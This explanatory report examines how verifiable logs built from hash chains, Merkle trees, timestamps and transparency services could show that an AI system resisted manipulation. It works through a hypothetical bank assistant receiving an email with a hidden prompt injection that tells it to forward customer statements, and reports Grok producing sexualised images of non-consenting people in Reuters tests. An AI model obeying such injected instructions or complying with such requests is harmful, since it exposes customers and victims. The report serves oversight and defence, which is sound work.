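# Verifiable logs as evidence that an AI system resisted manipulation

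## What would an operator have to prove?

A verifiable log is an automatic, time-ordered record that people other than its keeper can check. Engineers developed such logs for website certificates and software releases, and some now propose them for artificial intelligence. The company that runs an AI system would record what the system received and did, and a regulator, customer or court could later check the record instead of relying on the company's account. One proposed use is to show that a system resisted manipulation. No regulator is known to have ruled yet on a cryptographic record of that kind, so much of the subject consists of legal duties and engineering proposals.

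Suppose a bank gives its staff an email assistant, built on a language model, that can read incoming mail, look up customer files and send messages. On 12 October 2026 it receives what looks like an ordinary mortgage enquiry. The email also contains an instruction to forward customer statements to an outside address, written in white type on a white background so that the model can read it but a person can't see it. The assistant answers the enquiry and forwards nothing. The following March the bank's regulator asks about such attacks, and the bank wants to reply that its assistant resisted one on 12 October.

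The bank may well be right, but the supervisor has good reason to ask what evidence supports its reply, because the bank configured the assistant, keeps the records and stands to gain from the answer.

Manipulation means input crafted to make an AI system break its rules. In a jailbreak, the user tries to persuade the system to ignore its restrictions, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the system reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or, at the bank, an email. An adversarial input is data with small changes that cause a model to misread it. For example, changing a few pixels in a scanned cheque might make the model read one amount as another.

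The bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the system, though another company probably trained the model. The system may include a guardrail, which is software that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block them, such as a filter that stops account numbers from leaving the bank by email. The log records which message came in, what the model produced and what the guardrail did.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures make a log checkable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The common function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same bits, and changing one comma gives quite different ones. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that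 the holder of the private key signed exactly these data. Neither tool can establish that the data are true. The bank's signature on an entry reading "no statements forwarded" proves only that the bank vouched for the entry.

### Seven claims in one sentence

The statement "Our assistant resisted this attack on this date" contains at least seven claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

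1. The record is unaltered. What the supervisor reads in March has to match what the system wrote in October. A hash helps only if the bank lodged the fingerprint with someone else at the time, since a bank that holds both log and fingerprint can rewrite the one and recompute the other.
2. The time is right. The date in the entry came from a clock that the bank controls, and nothing about a signature stops the bank from signing in March an entry that bears an October date.
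3. The record identifies the system and its version. The assistant of 12 October was a particular model with particular instructions, settings and guardrails. If the bank swapped the model on 20 October, the entry describes a system that no longer exists, and a product name alone would conceal the change.
4. The supervisor can tell what the attack was. An entry reading "prompt injection blocked" might refer to a skilled attack or to a newsletter with odd formatting.
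5. The outcome is clear. The statements stayed in the bank, but several histories fit that fact. The model may have ignored the instruction, or a guardrail may have caught the outgoing message. If the mail software had already stripped out the white text, the manipulation never reached the assistant and there was nothing to resist. If the outgoing mail server happened to be down, the attack worked on the assistant and the bank was lucky.
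6. The operator left nothing out. Engineers call this property completeness. Perhaps the same email arrived forty times and succeeded twice, and the bank is showing one of the other thirty-eight. Every check on that one entry would pass.
7. The result says something about other attacks. A supervisor who wants to know whether the next email will fail too is asking about robustness, which is a rate over many attempts and cannot be read off a single one.

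Hashes and signatures mainly help show whether a log was altered and, with outside help, when its entries were made. They cannot show whether an entry was accurate when the system wrote it, because a false entry can be hashed and signed too. How much the operator's other claims matter depends on who is asking. A dispute over one customer's statements may depend entirely on the outcome on one day, and robustness is hardly relevant. A supervisor deciding whether the bank may keep using the assistant cares mainly about robustness and little about the outcome on any one day.

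### Two meanings of "attestation"

To back such claims, operators often offer an "attestation", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), also known as RFC 9943, is an internet standard for append-only logs of signed statements. Its glossary takes both definitions from publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

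In one definition, attestation is a process between machines in which a device signs "a set of measurements securely stored in hardware" and the requester checks both the signature and the measurements. Each measurement is typically a hash of software that the device loaded. In the other definition, a person or an organisation decides that requirements have been met, then issues a statement that "fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated".

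At the bank, a hardware attestation might help identify the system by showing that a server had loaded a certain build of the assistant on 12 October. An organisational attestation might be a letter from the compliance department stating that the assistant meets the bank's policy on prompt injection. The department could be sincere and still be relying on a test from the previous spring. Neither attestation records what happened when the email arrived. Both can carry a valid digital signature, which is one reason people mistake one for the other. Birkholz and colleagues recommend qualifying the word "attestation" to suit the audience.

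### Grok, January 2026

The bank is invented. Regulators' need for evidence about AI safeguards became pressing because of Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social media platform X. In late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images generated between 25 December and 1 January. *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* (Tsimitakis, 2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

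The public assurances came in three stages within two weeks. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that a post from Grok's own account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. On 9 January, X restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, although Tsimitakis cites reports that similar functions remained available elsewhere, including on the standalone Grok website. On 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. According to the announcement, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the measures applied to all users, including paying subscribers, and X would also block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

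An outsider could verify little from that announcement. The passages Kapoor quotes describe what the measures were meant to do, but give no software version, starting time or count of requests blocked or missed. Officials' responses were still mostly positive. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, called the measures "a welcome development" but kept open the investigation it had begun on 12 January.

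Meanwhile, the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* traces the order to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and mentions a similar order from January 2025 about X's recommender systems. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier summarized the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them". The order addresses deletion, but it cannot supply log entries that X's systems never wrote, and it gives the Commission no technical way to detect an edited one.

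With no records to inspect, outsiders could only test the system themselves. *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, in The Independent, reports that nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, did so after X announced the curbs. They submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. For each request, they invented a story in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. Some prompts added that the person was shy or a victim of abuse.

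In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27–28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts. The reporters also gave identical or near-identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, which makes it hard to argue that the requests were too ambiguous for a safeguard to catch. X and xAI did not answer detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

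Grok's rate of compliance fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds. Reuters could not tell whether the model had changed, the policy had changed or the difference was random. Chance is a plausible explanation, because if the underlying rate had stayed the same and each prompt were an independent trial, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten. The reporters had their prompts and the responses but did not know which version of the system had answered. Without that information, nobody outside X could say why the rate fell.

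Grok's 24 failures to produce the requested image across the two rounds were also hard to interpret. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it gave no response, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different people. Counting all 24 as successes for the safeguard would be generous. The bank faces the same difficulty with its mail server. After the Grok case, engineers proposed a standard record for refusals that would distinguish these outcomes.

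The Reuters test provides limited evidence about manipulation. The reporters asked openly and often volunteered reasons to refuse, so the results show how the safeguard handled plain requests, not whether it could resist a clever attack. The results also do not prove that X's announcement was false. The announcement covered Grok's public account on X, which had stopped producing the same flood of images, and, in some countries, Grok within X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts three variants of Grok, so an accurate assurance about one can still mislead a reader who has another in mind.

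### Where the investigations stand

The official inquiries cover more than whether Grok refused a given prompt. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case it opened on 26 January concerns whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X submitted a special risk assessment before doing so. Even perfectly authenticated records of refusals would address only part of that.

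X did submit organisational attestation over the years. Vergnolle examined its three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged the controls to be "managed". A tamper-evident log would have preserved those reports unchanged, including their omission of Grok.

In Britain, Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it had sent X legally binding requests for information. Companies must answer these accurately, completely and on time or face fines, so for now the completeness of the evidence depends on a legal threat rather than on any property of the records. Ofcom added that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover chatbots used in that way, so whether it has a case depends on which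 Grok service produced the image.

The newest official account is Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October. The case is still open, but Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see some age-gated pornography. Ofcom has made no findings on the child-protection duties it set aside. It has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its evidence, and it aims to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

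Other authorities have acted faster. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). In November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

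The European Commission has announced no such conclusion. Its enforcement list of 24 July 2026 contained no preliminary findings on Grok, and the latest entry for X was the acceptance of an action plan on 15 July. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open. The order to preserve Grok's records expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it.

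## How can an outsider tell that a log has not been altered?

The European Commission would need a reference that X can no longer change to detect an edit in the Grok records that X must keep. Usually this is a hash of the records that the operator sent to someone else when the records were made. Engineers do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who holds the hash and how much they can check with it.

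Suppose first that the bank keeps its log in an ordinary database. Each row holds a time, an email, the assistant's output and the guardrail's decision. In March, anyone with administrator rights can change an October entry from "forwarded" to "blocked", and the row will look as if the system had originally written it that way. The audit logs built into operating systems are no safer. In *Right to History*, Jing Zhang (2026) describes PunkGo, a logging system for AI agents, and notes that Linux keeps its audit log in plain text files, which a user with full privileges can edit silently. The bank can limit who has those privileges, but the supervisor would have to trust the bank about that too.

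### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry is tied to everything before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the usual formula. The chain starts from h₀, a string of zeros, and for each new entry eₙ the computer calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If somebody alters entry 5 in a log of eight, h₅ changes, and so do h₆, h₇ and h₈, because each hash is computed partly from the one before it. Kao proves that anyone who could build two different logs with the same final hash could also find two different files with the same hash.

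In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested an open-source library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. In 2,000 trials, the test program edited a field, swapped two events, deleted one or inserted a forged one, and the check caught every change. This result follows from how the chain is built, as Nakrani acknowledges, so the trials mainly show that the software has no obvious bug.

They also assume that a forger changes an entry and leaves the later hashes alone. The bank runs the software that computes the hashes, so it can alter entry 5, recalculate h₅ to h₈ and save a chain that passes every check. Nakrani concedes that AuditWeave cannot by itself stop someone who controls the storage from doing this. Signing the entries does not prevent this either, because the bank holds the private key and can sign the altered version. A purely internal chain is therefore decent evidence that an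 intruder without the key has not altered the log, but poor evidence that the operator has not.

A hash chain can miss a change to the newest entry because no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Their hash chain revealed nine of the edits and missed the one to the final event.

Both problems disappear if the supervisor received h₈ in October, because a rewritten chain would end in a different value. But to check a single entry this way, the supervisor has to work through every later entry to reach the final hash. That could mean nearly a million entries, most of them about other customers.

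### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes that check much shorter. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. For eight entries, d1 to d8, the tree looks like this:

```
                       R
                /             \
          N1234                 N5678
         /     \               /     \
      N12       N34         N56       N78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
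    L1   L2   L3   L4     L5   L6   L7   L8
    |    |    |    |      |    |    |    |
    d1   d2   d3   d4     d5   d6   d7   d8

L5    = H(0 ‖ d5)              (likewise for the other entries)
N56   = H(1 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)         (likewise for the other pairs)
N5678 = H(1 ‖ N56 ‖ N78)
R     = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678)
```

The 0 marks an entry and the 1 marks a pair of hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) requires such markers because a forger could otherwise present a pair of hashes as an entry. The bank signs the top value R together with the number of entries and sends them to the supervisor.

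Now suppose that d5 is the entry for the email of 12 October and that the assistant did forward the statements. In November the bank replaces d5 with a false entry, d5′, which reads "nothing forwarded". It then has to recalculate the path from that entry to the top:

```
L5′    = H(0 ‖ d5′)              no longer equals L5
N56′   = H(1 ‖ L5′ ‖ L6)         no longer equals N56
N5678′ = H(1 ‖ N56′ ‖ N78)       no longer equals N5678
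R′     = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678′)   no longer equals R
```

Four of the fifteen hashes change, including the top one, which goes from R to R′. The supervisor holds R, so the altered log fails the comparison. The bank can sign R′ as well, but then it has signed two different top values for the same eight entries, which is hard to explain.

If the bank never sent R to anyone, the tree protects the log no better than the chain did, because the bank can rebuild the tree and sign the new top value.

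### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A supervisor who holds R can check d5 without seeing the rest of the log. The bank sends d5 with an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes L6, N78 and N1234. The supervisor calculates L5 from d5, hashes it with L6 to get N56, hashes that with N78 to get N5678, and hashes that with N1234 to get the top value. If the result equals R, d5 was in the log when the bank signed it.

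The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof for a log of eight entries needs 3 hashes, and one for a log of a million entries needs 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 20-hash proof is 640 bytes. Jing Zhang measured a proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches this calculation.

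The supervisor may also want to know that the bank has only added to the log since the last visit. Suppose the bank handed over a top value R6 when the log had six entries and R when it had eight. With six entries, the tree's top value was

R6 = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N56)

The bank now sends N1234, N56 and N78. The supervisor combines N1234 with N56 and compares the result with R6, then combines that result with N78 and compares the new result with R. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the bank had altered entry 5 after computing R6, the first comparison would require the original N56 and the second would require the changed hash, N56′, so no single hash could pass both. Engineers call this a consistency proof. For a million entries, it takes at most 21 hashes.

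In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described a tree of this kind for tamper-evident logs. According to Jing Zhang, a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for their log of 80 million events. Laurie and colleagues use essentially the same tree, with a different rule for logs whose length is not a power of two.

The bank can still falsify any entry not yet covered by a top value that an outsider holds. If it sends the supervisor a top value every quarter, it has up to three months to rewrite an entry. The dates in the log also come from the bank's own clock.

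### Trusted timestamps

A supervisor is unlikely to collect hashes from every bank every hour, but a time-stamping authority can provide a similar service. The idea goes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the protocol now known as RFC 3161 and lists as relevant two patents that Haber and Stornetta filed in August 1990.

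The bank sends the authority a hash, for instance R. The authority adds a unique serial number and the time from a trustworthy source, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the log. Under the protocol, it may check only the hash's length and which hash function the bank used.

The token shows that the data existed before a certain time, whatever legal weight a court gives it. If the token for R is dated 18:00 on 12 October, the bank did not write d5 the following March. But the token does not rule out that the bank wrote a false d5 at 17:55 that day, or a week in advance.

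The bank can therefore backdate an entry only until an outside timestamp covers that part of the log. If no token covers it by 20 October, the bank can still invent an entry dated 12 October. But the earliest token it can then obtain will be dated 20 October, and the supervisor can ask why the entry went eight days without a timestamp. If the bank obtains a token every hour, it has about an hour to invent an entry.

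The arrangement depends on the authority's private key. Anyone who steals it can issue backdated tokens, and according to Adams and colleagues, nobody can then trust any token signed with that key. The authority's record of issued tokens may help distinguish genuine tokens from false ones, as may a second token from a different authority. Keys also have a limited life, so a bank that keeps records for many years should have its old tokens stamped again before they expire.

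The bank can also cheat without a stolen key. On 12 October it prepares two logs, one accurate and one altered to look better, and obtains a timestamp token for each. In March it can present either log with a genuine timestamp from 12 October. An outsider may not discover the other log, because the tokens do not name the customer who requested them and the protocol does not require the authority to publish a list of the tokens it issues.

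### Registration with a transparency service

The trick fails if every top value the bank submits goes into a log that somebody else keeps, under the bank's name. That is roughly what a transparency service offers. RFC 9943, the standard by Birkholz and colleagues, describes how such a service should work. Its use cases all come from software supply chains, where a statement might be a list of a program's components or the result of a security test. The service treats the content as opaque, so a bank could register the top value of its assistant's log in the same way:

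1. The bank writes a statement, for example "top value R, eight entries", and signs it. If the content is too large or too sensitive to send, the statement can contain only its hash.
2. The bank submits the statement for registration. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy and adds the statement to its own append-only log.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof for that log. The sample receipt printed in the standard happens to cover a log of eight entries and contains three hashes.

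The supervisor can check a receipt offline with the service's public key. To verify d5, the supervisor needs a proof from d5 to R in the bank's log and a proof from the statement containing R to the top of the service's log.

Anyone with access to the service can also list all the statements the bank has registered there. If the bank registers both an accurate log and a flattering one, both appear in the list. The service must also register its own policy and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks the service made at the time.

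A receipt does not mean that the service endorses the statement. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning the party that signed it. The bank can still register a false entry or leave an event out of its log. The order of registration also does not show the order in which the bank signed its statements, unless the service's policy guarantees that it does.

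### Different logs for different people

The supervisor now relies on the service instead of the bank. A dishonest service could keep two logs and show the one containing R to the supervisor and the one containing R′ to a customer who is suing the bank. This is called equivocation, and each log would still have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs.

Hashing alone cannot prevent someone from showing different logs to different people. Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", but it means only that two different logs cannot end in the same hash. Showing two people logs with different final hashes does not violate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the problem by splitting a log at ten positions and continuing each copy as a valid log. Their verifier detected all ten splits when it had an outside reference and none when it did not.

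The obvious remedy is for recipients to compare top values. Laurie and colleagues call this "gossip" and leave its definition to research. They say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until such checks exist.

Independent organisations called witnesses make the comparison routinely. Each witness receives every new top value, demands a consistency proof linking it to the last one it saw, and countersigns only if the proof holds. A supervisor who requires three countersignatures can be deceived only if all three witnesses fail or collude with the service. If anyone finds two conflicting top values, the service's signatures on them are lasting evidence of its misconduct.

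A bank can also register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts, as RFC 9943 allows. All of those services would then have to take part in the deception.

Another option is to publish the top value where everyone sees the same thing, such as a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues collect 100 events into a Merkle tree with top value M and then compute a value A to publish:

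Aₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Aₜ₋₁)

Because each published value includes the previous one, a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Publishing these values for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine assumed prices with the computing charge measured in 100 transactions on a test network. With batches of 100 events and one event per second, the operator has at most 100 seconds to rewrite an event before its batch's value is published. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

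Anchoring still requires the supervisor to know which blockchain account belongs to the bank. Otherwise, the bank could anchor two logs from two accounts. The blockchain also stores only hashes, so if the bank loses the entries, the anchor shows that a log existed but not what was in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think a timestamp or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor beforehand. A regulated bank is usually in that position, since its supervisor can name the services it accepts. A public blockchain is more useful to two companies that share no regulator and distrust each other's choice of intermediary.

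### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses Merkle-tree logs on a large scale. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party may be able to impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public, append-only logs. Browsers can reject unlogged certificates, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

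On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certification authority owned by Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate announces a certificate that is about to be issued. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google discovered the pre-certificate through the logs. Chrome had required logging for this class of certificate since January, and the entry was in logs run by two companies, Google and DigiCert.

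Symantec then investigated itself and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", so the logs allowed an outsider to correct the company's own account.

But logs help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company learned of them only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out. Three were still valid when Youfu Zhang described them publicly on 3 September in *Incident Report*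 (2025). Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates.

The precedent only partly applies to AI logs. Google could recognise the false certificate because it knew which certificates it had ordered. A supervisor has no independent list of the emails that the bank's assistant received, and no browser rejects an assistant whose log lacks a receipt. Certificate Transparency is good evidence that outsiders can check that past entries in a very large log have not been altered. It is weaker evidence that they would spot a false entry about a blocked email.

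### What it costs

This kind of logging is fast. Nakrani estimates that a single step in an AI system, such as running the model or searching documents, typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Adding a hash takes a small fraction of a millisecond. *CascadeLedger* (2026) also reports measurements for chains of language models, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports them for a Merkle-tree log meant for small devices.

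| Source | Measured cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 22 microseconds per event | 10,000 events, Python, one 2.8 GHz processor core |
| Kao | 28 microseconds per signed event | Synthetic events, Rust, one thread on a 3.0 GHz server |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds (median) and 512 bytes per event | 10,000 simulated tool calls, 30 runs, Python, Apple computer with 16 GB of memory |
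| *CascadeLedger* | 410 microseconds (median) and 1,542 bytes per request, for the hashing layer | About four events per request |
| Jing Zhang | 665 to 1,274 microseconds (median) per action | 200 runs, Rust, desktop PC with a solid-state drive |
| *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* | More than 130,000 entries per second | Logs of 10,000 entries, no blockchain |

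These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they cover different work. PunkGo is slow mainly because it writes to disk and updates the tree for every action, which limits it to about 400 actions per second. Agent Flight Recorder took 48 microseconds in total to record an event. In the same test, an unprotected log took 20 microseconds and used 272 bytes, so the protection accounts for a little over half the time. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds to each.

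Median times may not reflect the slow cases. In Agent Flight Recorder, one event in a hundred closes a batch and triggers the signing of a blockchain transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds. PunkGo reloads all its earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry, which forced Jing Zhang to abandon a test with 100,000 entries. The flaw is in the program, not in Merkle trees, but an operator with a busy system would run into it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) addresses heavy loads by moving the whole logging system into the core of the operating system.

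Logs also take little time to check and little space to store. AuditWeave verified a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. If an assistant generates 100,000 events a day at 512 bytes per event, each day's log would take about 51 megabytes.

None of these timings includes waiting for a response from a timestamping authority, a transparency service or a blockchain. An operator can request these responses in the background and for many entries at once, so that users notice no delay. However, larger batches give the operator more time to rewrite the log. In the model used by Bindschaedler and colleagues, batches of 1,000 events give the operator about 17 minutes.

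## What must the record of one resisted attack contain?

A tamper-evident log can still contain a useless entry. If an entry reads only "prompt injection blocked", the supervisor cannot tell what input arrived, what the assistant tried to do, or what stopped it.

The most specific proposal for a better entry grew out of the Grok case. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) defines fields for recording that an AI system declined to produce something. Under SCITT, the architecture described in RFC 9943, the operator would sign each record and register it with a transparency service.

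The proposal is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Version 04 dates from 24 October 2026 and expires in April 2027. It is an individual submission rather than the work of a standards group. Kamimura writes for the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes the format and has published a trial program. Nobody has checked that program against the draft's fields, and Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else.

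### Four kinds of event

Every event has a type, a unique identifier, a time and the name of the system that created it. The other fields depend on the type:

| Event | Meaning | Also required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Hashes of images or other non-text inputs, session, pseudonym of the requester, model, content policy |
| DENY | The system refused | Identifier of the attempt | Risk category, risk score, reason, whether a human reviewer was involved |
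| GENERATE | The system produced content | Identifier of the attempt | Hash of the output |
| ERROR | The system failed | Identifier of the attempt | Error code, error message |

In Kamimura's example, an image generator receives a photograph and a text prompt. It records an ATTEMPT with a hash of each. One second later, it records a DENY that gives the request's category as non-consensual intimate imagery, with a score of 0.94.

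These categories would have helped sort Grok's failures in the Reuters test. Open refusals would count as DENY, generic errors as ERROR, and pictures of different people as GENERATE.

The optional fields are a weakness because an operator can follow the draft and still leave out the model, the policy and the reason for the refusal. The record is then only a signed claim that the system refused something at a certain time. Operators may add their own fields, so the bank can record more, but the draft does not require it to.

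The system must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. Otherwise the operator could wait for the result and log only the requests that its safeguards handled well. The draft requires exactly one outcome for each attempt, so a missing outcome is visible once the attempt is registered. In version 04, Kamimura replaced an earlier statement that this order "prevents" selective logging with one that it makes such logging detectable among registered attempts. Kamimura considers daily registration enough for voluntary use, but a bank that registers daily could drop an embarrassing attempt and its outcome before that day's registration.

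The operator collects the events in an "Evidence Pack" for a regulator or auditor. A typical pack contains the events, the receipts from the transparency service, the public keys for checking signatures, the result of matching attempts to outcomes, and a manifest that lists the files with their hashes. The January version of the draft, also by Kamimura (2026), includes a sample manifest with 145,000 attempts, 140,000 generated outputs, 4,500 refusals and 500 errors. The outcomes match the attempts, but the manifest gives a total of 150,000 events instead of 290,000, the sum of attempts and outcomes. The figures are only illustrative, but the discrepancy is a good reason for a supervisor to recount the events instead of relying on the summary.

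### Why the bank's email does not fit

Kamimura had content generators in mind, where the person making the request is usually the one trying to misuse the system. At the bank, the attack comes from a stranger's email, not from the bank that set the task. The assistant read the email and wrote a reply, so the event counts as a GENERATE under the draft's definitions. If the assistant had also forwarded the customer statements, the event would probably still be a GENERATE. A hash of the output, if the bank recorded one, would differ but wouldn't show what the output said.

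Requiring one outcome per attempt also causes problems. If the assistant answers the mortgage enquiry but a guardrail blocks the forwarding, the same email leads to both a GENERATE and a DENY.

Kamimura leaves the refused actions of agents, meaning AI systems that use tools, to a separate internet-draft. Sabey (2026), in *Refusal Transparency*, describes a signed report called a Refusal Digest. The operator starts a fresh, isolated copy of the system that governs its agents and runs a published set of attacks against it. For each attack, the report contains:

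- a description of the attack and of the guard that should stop it
- the exact error message with which the system refused
- a list of "forbidden" event types, which the log would contain if the attack had worked
- the complete log of the attempt

A reader checks the signatures and confirms that no forbidden event appears in the log of a refused attack. If an attack gets through, the operator has to record an "unexpected_pass". The report is still valid, so a reader who wants to know whether every attack failed also needs to check the count of these entries. The software derives the identifiers in each log from a 32-byte number that is new for every run, so that the operator can't reuse an old log.

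Sabey acknowledges that the operator is testing itself and that nothing in the report links the tested copy to the live build. An operator with the signing keys could also write a false log that includes a new number. For the bank, the bigger limitation is that the attacks are staged. A digest might show that a copy of the assistant's controls stopped a similar attack in September, but it would contain nothing about the email of 12 October.

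The list of forbidden events is still worth borrowing. The bank can define in advance which events in its log would show that an attack succeeded, such as a message sending customer data to an address no employee approved. The supervisor can then search for that event without relying on the bank's description of the outcome, as long as the log includes every outgoing message.

### The bank's record, field by field

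Several proposals cover large parts of what the bank needs, but none covers all of it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on AI agents. In its chapter on auditability, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They also ask for traces of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved material influenced it.

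*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts more weight on versions and approvals. In one of its hypothetical cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product, and investigators must find out which model, prompt template and settings were live that day and who approved them. Another internet-draft, *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), proposes a signed receipt for each decision by an agent, to show who made it and under what policy.

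Put together, these ideas suggest a record like this for the email of 12 October:

| Field | Entry | What the supervisor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Attempt 48213, session 9071 | Which later entries belong to this email |
| Time received | 10:42:07 | The date in the bank's claim, as far as outside timestamps support it |
| Email as delivered | Hash, plus an encrypted copy in a separate store | Whether the email contained an attack |
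| Text given to the model | Hash, plus an encrypted copy | Whether the hidden instruction reached the model |
| Source | External sender, untrusted | Whether the assistant had grounds to obey the email |
| Task | Answer new mortgage enquiries, on behalf of the lending team | What the assistant was supposed to do |
| Model | Name requested and exact version used | Which model read the email |
| Configuration | Hash of the instructions, settings and tool list | Whether the bank has changed the assistant since |
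| Guardrail policy | Outgoing mail policy, version 14 | Which rules were in force |
| Permissions | May read customer files and send mail to any address | Whether the assistant could have carried out the instruction |
| Tool calls proposed | Look up mortgage rates; reply to the sender | Whether the assistant tried to forward anything |
| Guardrail decisions | Both calls allowed | Whether a guardrail had to step in |
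| Tool calls made | Rates returned; mail server accepted one message (hash and encrypted copy) | What left the bank, and where it went |
| Human decision | None required | Whether an employee prevented the harm |
| Outcome | Enquiry answered, no forwarding proposed | Whether the bank's summary fits the entries above |
| Later finding | 3 November: security team finds white text and classes it as prompt injection | When and how the bank learned of the attack |
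| Receipts | One for the batch of 12 October, one for that of 3 November | Whether the bank has changed either part |

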